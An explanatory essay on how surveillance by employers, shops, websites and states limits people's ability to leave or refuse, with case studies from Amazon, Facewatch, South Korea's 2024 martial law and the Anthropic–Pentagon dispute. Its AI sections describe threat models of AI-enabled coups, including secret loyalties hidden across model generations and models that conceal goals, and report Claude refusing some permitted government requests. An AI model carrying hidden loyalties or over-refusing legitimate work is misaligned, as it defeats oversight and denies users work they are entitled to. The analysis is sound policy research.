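People who need wages, groceries and a bank account have to deal with companies, usually under their own names. A company can dismiss a worker, bar a shopper or close an account, though it cannot imprison anyone. The usual remedy is to go elsewhere, but by Hirschman's reasoning about exit, that restrains a company only if a rival offers different terms. Leaving a warehouse that times every scan achieves little if the next one does the same, and a shopper barred from one supermarket is no better off at another that checks faces against the same list.

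### How software measures work

About two in three US workers are monitored electronically, according to the California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026). *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes employers tracking where staff are and how fast they finish tasks, and using the cameras on work phones and laptops. Burger King has announced an AI assistant in staff headsets that notes when cashiers don't say "please" and "thank you", according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

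*Algorithmic management* means using software for part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting the pace and scoring workers. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied it at Amazon's warehouses over two years, interviewing 16 workers and observing their online communities. Workers scan a badge at the start of a shift, linking the scanner to them. They then scan each item and shelf, and the software calculates a productivity rate from the time between scans. If it records more than three to five minutes without activity, the worker has to explain the gap to a manager. One interviewee said that more than two hours of such gaps meant instant dismissal. Another said that 99.6 per cent of the required rate still counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse.

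The records are often wrong. A broken conveyor belt lowers the scores of people who can do nothing about it, and the system logged one woman's working hour as a break. Managers decide whether to accept the worker's account or the software's record, so workers who get on well with them are safer. Some managers also edit the records to hide hours that would make their own results look bad. Restocking stations and clearing empty containers involve no scanning, so the system records little of that work. Software that interprets video or speech could measure it.

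### Workarounds, go-slows and organising

Amazon's workers have found several ways to raise their recorded rate without following the software's directions. When the system assigns a route with items far apart, some log out and wait five minutes for it to give the route to someone else. One picker printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them all in one place, which saved her repeated trips across the warehouse. A man with ten identical books to put away scanned one book and the shelf ten times, then shelved the whole pile at once.

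These tricks give workers some control over their day, but they don't lower the target, and a bad route that one person avoids goes to a colleague. Cheon and Erickson compare them to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw factory workers play to beat their quotas. Those games kept the workers amused and raised the company's output. The tricks could be easy to detect. A simple program could flag a worker who scans two shelves 50 metres apart within three seconds. But managers who depend on good figures may have little reason to look. Hungarian officials with crop quotas to fill similarly helped peasants hide land.

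A go-slow is harder to disguise than a trick, because it is supposed to reduce output. If a manager knows only that a team of 50 produced 5 per cent less than usual, anyone might be responsible. With output figures for each worker, the manager can see who slowed down and discipline the first few. This makes it riskier to go first. A go-slow can still work if nearly everybody joins, since the company cannot easily replace them all at once.

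Monitoring can also help an employer anticipate a union. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Amazon's supermarket chain Whole Foods was scoring its stores' risk of unionising, using measures such as staff turnover, racial diversity and distance from the nearest union office. The company didn't need to read anyone's messages to calculate these scores. But there is little evidence on how often monitoring stops workers from organising. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whose employer counted the minutes she spent with patients, told Bussewitz that she tried to organise a union, that few colleagues spoke up, and that she lost her job after a medical leave. Her account doesn't show that monitoring caused either outcome.

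### What monitoring does to output and quitting

*Money or Monitoring* (2025) randomly assigned 79 groups of production-line workers at a Chinese electric car factory to either normal supervision or one extra inspection a week for six weeks. The inspectors rated each worker on a form in the worker's presence. In a separate part of the study, some new employees received a bonus of 1,600 yuan, about half a month's pay, either promised with the job offer or given as a surprise after a month.

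| Treatment | Managers' score out of 100 | Hours worked per month | Still employed at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised bonus | no clear change | 16 to 21 more | 18.7% more likely |
| Surprise bonus | no clear change | 30 to 33 more | 55.1% more likely |
| Extra monitoring | 3.1 points higher, from 81.3 | no clear change | 12.5% less likely |

The monitored workers improved mainly on quality and safety. The managers who scored them also recorded the inspectors' visits, so they knew which groups were under extra scrutiny, and this may have influenced the scores. The rise in quitting is harder to dispute because the data came from personnel records. Including the cost of recruiting and training replacements, the extra monitoring cost the company more than it gained. The study tested human inspectors at a factory where about a quarter of new workers left within ten days, so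 monitoring software in an office might have different effects.

Studies of electronic monitoring give employers little reason to expect higher output. Daniel Ravid's 2022 meta-analysis, described in Scientific American, combined results from more than 23,000 people and found no correlation between monitoring and performance, though monitoring tended to increase stress. Ravid attributes the lack of correlation partly to workarounds, such as tapping a keyboard now and then while reading a book. A study of truck drivers found that electronic monitoring made them less likely to exceed their legal hours but more likely to crash.

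Some evidence favours monitoring. Top-performing freelancers on Upwork became nearly 20 per cent less productive when researchers, without giving a reason, let them switch off monitoring software. Productivity did not fall among those told they had earned this freedom through good work, so the explanation may have mattered as much as the software. An Australian mining company reported that headbands tracking brainwaves cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero.

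Surveys are weaker evidence because employers may be more likely to monitor workers who are already struggling. In ADP Research's *People at Work 2025*, workers who said their employer watched them were nearly three times less likely to report high productivity. ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control* describes another survey in which tracked and untracked staff reported equal productivity, but tracked staff were more stressed. Half of the managers already using tracking tools still planned to expand them. Employers may value monitoring for reasons other than output, such as collecting evidence to justify a dismissal.

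The factory experiment also shows how quitting can restrain an employer. Suppose closer monitoring of 100 workers adds £20,000 of output, and replacing a worker costs £3,000. If ten extra people quit, replacing them costs £30,000, which is more than the company gains, so it should stop. If every other local employer monitors just as closely, perhaps only two leave. Replacing them costs £6,000, so the company gains £14,000 overall, even though its workers dislike the monitoring just as much.

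Workers also have to know about the monitoring before they can compare jobs. New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine require employers to disclose it, but in states without such a law it can be hard to discover. Workers who quit may not escape the record either. Bussewitz reports that researchers at three US universities found common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other data with hundreds of outside companies. Future employers could use this data to reject applicants if somebody sold it to them, though the finding doesn't show that any do.

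### Rite Aid's secret watchlist

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint that the company settled in December 2023. The complaint described a database of tens of thousands of pictures, many of them poor images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the software reported a match, staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. According to FAS, staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

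The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched customers to suspects from thousands of miles away, and it flagged one person at dozens of shops across the country. False matches were more common in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, or tracked its errors afterwards.

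Customers could not protest by shopping elsewhere because Rite Aid did not tell them about its face recognition system and discouraged employees from revealing it. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid used such a system again, it would have to tell people when it added them to a database and answer their complaints in writing. These requirements gave customers a way to object, but applied only to Rite Aid.

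A company can also exclude people it correctly identifies. In 2022 Madison Square Garden Entertainment, which owns several large New York venues, used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it. One lawyer, who had not worked on the case against the company, was taking her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall. She could go to a show elsewhere, but not at Radio City, because the company is its only operator.

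### Shared lists in British shops

British shops have a serious problem with theft and violence. Police received more than 530,000 shoplifting complaints in the year to March 2025, Biometric Update reports. At that time the British Retail Consortium, a trade body, counted about 2,000 daily incidents of violence or abuse against shop workers. Its more recent figure is 1,600, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch appoints leading privacy barrister as UK retail facial recognition expands*. When Sainsbury's began a trial of facial recognition in two shops, its chief executive said safety had to come first, according to the BBC's *Sainsbury's to trial facial recognition to catch shoplifters*.

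Sainsbury's buys the service from Facewatch, a company that also supplies Budgens, Sports Direct, Home Bargains and others. A camera at the entrance compares each face with a watchlist and alerts staff to a match. By July 2026 the system was running in more than 55 Sainsbury's shops, with 150 more due by Christmas, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*. The total would be about 15 per cent of the chain's 1,400 shops.

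Sainsbury's reports that more than 90 per cent of identified offenders do not return. If the figure is accurate, the system protects staff in those shops. But offenders may have gone to shops without cameras, and any who came back unrecognised would not be counted as returning. If thieves move to neighbouring shops, those shops have a reason to install the same system.

Facewatch's customers can receive alerts about people whom other businesses have reported. Big Brother Watch criticised this sharing in 2022. According to Biometric Update, it reached other subscribers within eight miles of a London shop and up to 46 miles from a rural one. Facewatch's chief executive replied that it shared data "proportionately by geography". A circle with an eight-mile radius covers about 200 square miles, or a third of Greater London. One with a 46-mile radius covers more than 6,600 square miles, so a rural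 shopper without a car could lose access to every subscribing shop within reach. By 2025 Facewatch said that it shared data only about people who targeted several shops or had a history of violence or weapons.

Big Brother Watch (2026) describes cases that are hard to reconcile with that rule. Facewatch's watchlist wrongly labelled Danielle Horan a thief, and shops twice accused her and removed her after her data circulated among businesses in her area. The system had matched her face correctly. In another case, the system mistook a teenage girl for a shoplifter, and she was barred from other shops using it. These cases come from a campaign group and cannot show how common such mistakes are. But Facewatch counted more than 500,000 alerts in 2025, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean more than 500 alerts that could have led to false accusations.

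Sharing also lengthens the watchlist, which produces more false matches. At the Peterborough rate of one error in 33 million comparisons, a shop with 2,000 faces on its list would wrongly flag one visitor in 16,500. If five chains pooled lists of that size, each shop would wrongly flag one in 3,300. The errors would fall unevenly, since someone who resembles a listed thief may trigger an alert on every visit.

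The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, concluded in 2022 that Facewatch had broken several parts of the law, including rules on transparency and children's rights. After the company supplied more information and promised changes, the ICO (2023) decided to take no action but kept the right to reopen the case. Big Brother Watch's *Shops' use of live facial recognition* notes that the regulator allows shops to list only serious or repeat offenders. A person expelled from a shop may find that limit hard to enforce, because they have to ask a private company for the reason.

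Tesco plans to use face recognition on recorded footage, rather than scanning everyone live at the door, in more than 3,000 shops, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition* (2026). Jucan (2026), in *Unul dintre cele mai mari lanțuri de supermarketuri din lume*, describes the plan as extending Tesco's crime-reporting software to all its British shops. Shoppers who object to live scanning can therefore leave Sainsbury's for Tesco, but those who want no face recognition have one fewer large chain to choose from.

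### Age and identity checks online

Since 25 July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required websites that show pornography to people in Britain to check that users are adults. The rules also cover social media that allows some other kinds of harmful content. A user may upload an identity document, let software estimate their age from a selfie, or have a bank or phone company confirm that they are an adult. In December 2025, Australia began requiring major social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

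These checks do not have to reveal a pseudonymous user's name to the platform. Reddit's British system sends the photograph to a separate company, Persona, which tells Reddit only the result and the user's date of birth. Persona promised to delete the photographs within seven days, and the protection depends on such promises. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging platform, disclosed that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a customer service supplier. Some of those users had sent the pictures to appeal against a decision about their age.

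Many people avoid the checks. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through another country, so a website may not apply British rules. Proton VPN reported that hourly sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400 per cent when the checks began. Ofcom, which enforces the rules, gives a better measure of how many people were involved. Daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from about 650,000 before the checks began to a peak of 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Some of these users wanted a VPN for other reasons. People also fooled Discord's age estimation with the face of a character from the video game *Death Stranding*.

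Users can also leave for a website that ignores the law. David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in US states that had passed age-check laws with a weighted mix of states that had not. Searches for Pornhub, which often blocked access rather than check ages, fell by 51 per cent. Searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by 48 per cent, and searches for VPNs rose by 24 per cent. Users could exit, as Hirschman described, because a rival offered different terms, but the company that benefited was breaking the law.

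The checks respond to a real problem. Ofcom found that 8 per cent of British children aged 8 to 14 had visited a pornographic site or app in a single month. The evidence that checks reduce harm is much weaker. Australia's government announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts that appeared to belong to under-16s, but one child can have several accounts, and a child who loses them can still use a parent's. An adult who can afford a VPN and knows how to use one can still use a pseudonym without an identity check, at least while VPNs remain legal and websites accept them.

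### Companies that are hard to leave

Banks have good reasons to identify their customers and share information about fraud. Criminals stole about £1.17 billion from British customers in 2024, according to the trade body UK Finance. Many British banks report suspected fraudsters to a database run by Cifas, a non-profit organisation, where an entry can last six years. Someone with an entry may lose an account at one bank and then be refused one by others that check the same database. A wrongly listed customer therefore has to complain to the bank, to Cifas or eventually to the financial ombudsman.

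Sometimes a person relies on one company for so many services that leaving it is hard. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals at a nurse's request so that a doctor could examine them. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account. He lost his email, his photographs and, because Google was also his mobile provider, his phone number. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, as The New York Times reported in 2022. He could have joined another email service, but it could not have restored the messages, contacts and phone number he had lost.

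### When a company's list reaches the police

A shop's ban normally applies only on its own premises. Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, reported in July that Facewatch would soon notify police about four seconds after a listed person entered a shop. This could help staff facing a violent offender, who may leave before anyone can explain the danger by phone. It also means that a shop's accusation could bring an officer before any court has considered it.

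A wrongly listed shopper can avoid shops that use Facewatch, but switching shops does not help her once a police officer has stopped her. When the government buys phone records, an agency chooses a target and then looks for data. With these alerts, a private company chooses whom to list, and the police learn where that person is the next time she goes shopping.

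## When soldiers, officials and suppliers refuse

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. A president cannot personally guard a border, read intercepted messages or clear protesters from a square, and the soldiers, clerks and engineers who do these things can delay, leak or refuse. Similarly, an alert that someone on a watchlist has entered a shop has no effect until a police officer goes there. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

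If an operation needs 20 people and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If machines do most of the work and the operation needs only three people, the chance falls to 14 per cent.

A single refusal matters only if nobody else can do the refuser's job in time. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead China's 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and the army went in under other officers. Refusal can also serve bad causes, as when officials in the American South delayed desegregation for years after the Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that segregated schools were unconstitutional.

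### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. South Korea's constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demand it, so Yoon's success depended on whether they could meet. An army decree soon banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police closed the Assembly's gates, then let members through for about half an hour because keeping them out looked unlawful. They closed the gates again after the decree, and many members got in by climbing the fence.

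Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight and broke in through windows about 45 minutes later. Assembly staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers, while thousands of people gathered outside. Several officers and officials later testified that they had stalled or ignored orders that night.

| Who | Order | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled flights over central Seoul | Let the helicopters into restricted airspace | Withheld permission because nobody would explain the flight, until army headquarters approved it about 40 minutes later |
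| Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, head of special forces | Break down the doors and drag people out | Sent troops to the building but did not make them force their way into the chamber |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital's defence command | Go in and bring lawmakers out | Asked his commander to reconsider, and told another unit not to cross the river |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help find politicians for arrest | Did not help, and later told lawmakers about the list of names |
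| Military counterintelligence officers | Take the election commission's servers | Waited nearby after military lawyers objected |

Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag lawmakers out, but the Constitutional Court believed Kwak. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops began to leave, and Yoon lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m.

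The delay to the helicopters may have mattered most. Without it, soldiers could have landed soon after 11 p.m., when few members had reached the chamber. The vote ended martial law, which stalling alone could not have done, and gave hesitant officers a lawful reason to withdraw. The staff and the crowd bought time for the vote, though furniture barricades would not have stopped special forces who were willing to hurt people.

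When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited both citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their duties. Nobody can say how much each contributed. Yoon had also prepared badly, telling few of the people whose help he would need. Many people still obeyed, including the police at the gates and the soldiers who broke the windows.

### Three ways to do without human support

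Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without winning over soldiers and officials. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI. The argument concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber attack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

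*Singular loyalty* means that the AI systems in an army or government obey one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a rival power rushes to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues do not expect blind loyalty by default, because armies and governments would face pressure to make their systems follow the law, but they worry that leaders would push for blind loyalty anyway. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even its supporters.

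An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve its owner or the public but works for somebody else. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would help design the one after it, and eventually an army might buy robots controlled by one of its descendants. The robots would pass the army's tests and turn on the government later. Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but it would be much harder to carry a hidden loyalty through several generations and past a military's own checks.

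*Exclusive access* means that a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to design weapons without employing engineers who might blow the whistle, or to hack into the army's existing robots. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person, which would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that AI comes to use computation as efficiently as the human brain.

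### What a leader still needs people for

Armies have automated office work much further than physical force. By February 2026 American defence and intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the company's chief executive in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the best AI was not yet reliable enough to control weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Police work shows a similar early shift, since Chinese police hired fewer people after they bought AI.

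Office staff also refuse and leak, as the South Korean military lawyers and Snowden did. A government that automates the work of its analysts and legal advisers therefore removes some of the people who might refuse or leak, long before robots can do soldiers' physical work, such as carrying a struggling politician out of a building.

The physical work still needs many people. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions using only drones and ground robots, but soldiers operated the machines remotely. Robots also need repairs, power and ammunition. If an army replaced 1,000 soldiers with 1,000 robots and needed one technician for every 20, the leader would depend on 50 technicians, who are easier to select for loyalty, pay well and watch than 1,000 soldiers. If the technicians stopped work, the robots might keep running for days. A ruler may try to seize power in less time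 than that, as Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea lasted six hours. A repair strike would therefore do more to stop a ruler from holding power than from seizing it. Over a longer period, AI could also weaken ordinary strikes by taking over the work that gives employees bargaining power.

Rivalry is probably a stronger obstacle for now. Generals, ministers and company executives have reason to stop any one of them from commanding every machine, because the rest would lose power. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Dividing control this way works best against singular loyalty, because rivals can see it in the chain of command. They may not notice a secret loyalty until it is too late, and someone else's exclusive access to capable AI could leave them too weak to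 respond.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

An AI system that replaces an official could also be built to refuse some orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article for the *Fordham Law Review*, proposes that AI agents should serve the people who employ them only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their employer, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

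The article's case for AI agents that follow the law is strongest in government work, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from being held accountable afterwards. An agency might have to show that an AI agent follows the law before deploying it. Programmers would not need to translate every statute into code, since current models can read and reason about legal texts. The agents would not have to obey every minor law and could take some actions of uncertain legality. The article leaves open exactly which laws should bind them.

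AI agents could refuse orders more dependably than people, who risk prison and may lose their nerve. But copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same order. If an operation uses 20 copies of a model that has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses may be close to 5 per cent. It would be 64 per cent for 20 people who each had the same 5 per cent chance and decided independently. A single flaw in the model could therefore make every copy obey, although good training could make them all refuse.

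Somebody also has to decide what the law requires. The police outside South Korea's Assembly changed their minds about the gates twice in an hour. The constitution lets martial law restrict the press and the courts but does not mention restricting the Assembly. An AI agent that read it carefully could therefore have refused to help, while one trained to accept the government's interpretation would have enforced the decree. But if agents rely on their own reading, software will settle constitutional disputes that people expect judges to decide, although judges can rarely rule within six hours.

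Some oppressive orders are legal. Russian law allows travel bans on men who ignore a conscription summons, so an AI agent that follows the law would enforce them. American agencies buy location data because they believe they don't need a warrant for it, and an AI agent that agreed would analyse the data.

Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can usually weaken its refusals with further training. A government could require several people to approve any retraining and let outside auditors test the result, but a leader who controlled those people could still get round the rule. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that safeguards could still deter leaders who would try only if it looked easy.

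### Anthropic and the US defence department

Anthropic's contracts for military work had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

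Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can combine records that agencies already buy without a warrant into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was too unreliable. He accepted that the department, rather than a company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The department's spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported. It objected to a supplier setting limits beyond the law. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said company leaders had told him the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for any exception to the company's two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation,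 although Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use. The department's concern is reasonable because commanders cannot wait for a company's permission during a battle, and voters cannot remove the company's executives.

The government did far more than end a contract. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and the department formally designated it a security risk a few days later.

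Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts because the department had relied on two different procurement laws. It won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, and that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott by contractors. Part of her reasoning was that the government had continued to seek Anthropic's help. On 4 March, two days after writing a memo that called the company hostile, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement. Lin noted that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

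The designation under the other law stayed in force, and Michael said after the California ruling that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled by two votes to one that the department could exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, rather than because of the company's views on AI regulation.

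Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by Anthropic (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, Anthropic has a judgment against the wider punishment, but the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

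The two courts also described Claude's ability to refuse differently. Lin found that the limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it, and could not see the department's prompts, so it might never have known if the department had broken the terms. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. In 2025, for instance, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

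The majority treated uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as intended as part of the security risk. A government could use the same reasoning to reject law-following AI because it might refuse an illegal order. Legislators would probably have to require such systems, since officials would have little reason to buy AI meant to restrain them.

### When another supplier will agree

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department could choose from many other suppliers. OpenAI made its own deal with the department hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Elon Musk's xAI had already signed one, according to Common Dreams.

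An operation that needs 20 people may fail if one of them refuses, but a government that needs one AI supplier is stopped only if every capable supplier refuses. If four companies could do the work and each independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of all four refusing would be about 6 per cent (0.5⁴). The US government also had time to replace its supplier. Hegseth allowed six months for the move away from Claude, whereas Yoon had only minutes to replace a reluctant general before the Assembly voted.

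A supplier that refuses alone can still cause the government difficulty. Replacing Claude meant removing it from classified systems, and Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, so a company that takes over the work may face objections from its own staff. By April, agencies including NASA and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. A supplier has some bargaining power, but only while its product is clearly better than its competitors'.

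Forethought recommends that governments buy AI from several companies, which makes it harder for any one company to control a government's AI through a secret loyalty. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to get around one company's refusal. A law against a particular use would bind every supplier, so a company that wanted to refuse would not lose the contract to one willing to comply.

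## Whether surveillance prevents protest

A government with a willing supplier can use AI to prevent a protest, either by making people afraid to attend or by detaining the organisers. It can also let the protest happen, identify people from recordings and arrest them afterwards. If people turn out despite the surveillance, it can clear the streets by force, which does not require face recognition. When a protest ends in gunfire, surveillance has failed to keep everyone at home. Arrests a week later show that police could identify people who had protested, but not that anyone else will stay away next time.

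### How a little fear can stop a crowd

A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up a lawful activity because they fear somebody is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects less often after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. This finding may not apply to protest, because reading an article is a private act and a protester's decision depends heavily on what other people do.

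The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this dependence in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In one example, 100 people will each join a protest once enough others have. Anna needs nobody else, Ben needs one other person, Carla needs two, and so on up to someone who needs 99. Anna goes out, Ben joins her, then Carla does, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If police detain Anna the night before, nobody goes. If she remains free but a new camera makes Ben wait for two others instead of one, she protests by herself.

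A small increase in fear can therefore prevent a large protest, or make no difference if enough people are still willing to go first. Under this model, famous protests are also poor evidence about the effect of surveillance, because they are the ones that formed despite the cameras, and protests that never started leave no record.

Fear also depends on what people believe surveillance can do, and they may overestimate it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. They argue that the bluff is fragile because frightened people hide their grievances, so rulers underestimate the discontent, and because fear can turn to anger once everyone has seen the system fail.

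### Police purchases and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared government purchases of face recognition with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. The episodes came from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. To find the purchases, the researchers searched nearly three million procurement contracts for those between face recognition companies and police or other security agencies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

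Police bought more face recognition technology after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology prevents unrest, because a simple comparison between places could make it look like a cause.

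Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. Storms can keep people indoors, or bring them out if officials respond badly, and the police do not choose when storms arrive. A statistical program searched 18 weather measures and their combinations for those that best predicted unrest. Its top choice was thunder on days when unrest broke out somewhere else in China. The researchers then asked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more face recognition. In simplified form, their equation is

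unrest = *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃*AW* + other factors,

where *W* is how strongly the weather favours unrest and *A* is the amount of face recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. Unrest, *W* and *A* are all in standard deviations from their averages. The other factors include lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country.

In the basic version, *b*₂ is 0.918 and *b*₃ is −0.227. Where police have an average amount of face recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. Where they have one standard deviation more face recognition, the same weather raises unrest by 0.691 standard deviations (0.918 − 0.227), about a quarter less. One standard deviation of unrest is about 18.5 episodes per quarter, so the weather would bring about 17 extra episodes without the additional face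 recognition and about 13 with it. These numbers are large compared with the average of 2.4 episodes because unrest varies widely between places and quarters.

| One standard deviation more of | Effect of the weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police face recognition | 25 to 29% smaller |
| Police face recognition combined with cameras | 62 to 70% smaller |
| Cameras alone | no clear change |
| Face recognition companies' products for other agencies | about 5% smaller, which could be chance |

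The ranges come from four versions of each calculation, which allow for different local conditions such as population and government revenue. Beraja and colleagues put the reduction from combining face recognition with cameras at half, although their coefficients imply somewhat more. But the same estimates link the combination to more unrest when the weather is average, perhaps because places prone to unrest buy more of both. When the weather is one standard deviation above average, the net effect is about 35 per cent less unrest.

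The last row of the table is a placebo test, based on purchases from face recognition companies by hospitals, schools and state banks. If competent local governments simply bought more technology and also had less unrest, these purchases should have predicted less unrest too, and they did not clearly do so. The test supports the explanation that police use of the technology reduced unrest, but it is not conclusive. In a rough calculation that treats the estimates for police and non-police purchases as independent, the difference between them falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

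### What the Chinese estimates establish

There is better causal evidence that unrest leads police to buy face recognition than that these purchases affect unrest. Unrest caused by the weather also led police to buy more face recognition, and weather by itself did not predict purchases.

Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that cities' purchases of face recognition, unlike the weather, were far from random. A city that buys it may also recruit informers or press local journalists to ignore protests, and either could weaken the link between weather and reported unrest. The researchers checked several rival explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' hopes of promotion, and none accounted for the result. However, the basic estimate is fairly imprecise and is statistically significant only at a lenient threshold. It meets the usual threshold when the calculation accounts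 for population.

The estimated reduction in protests alone was about a third, and there was no clear effect on public demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy. The figures cannot show whether people stayed at home out of fear or police detained the organisers first. The systems date from 2020 or earlier, and face recognition has improved a great deal since, so the effect could be larger now. Beraja and colleagues do not argue that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

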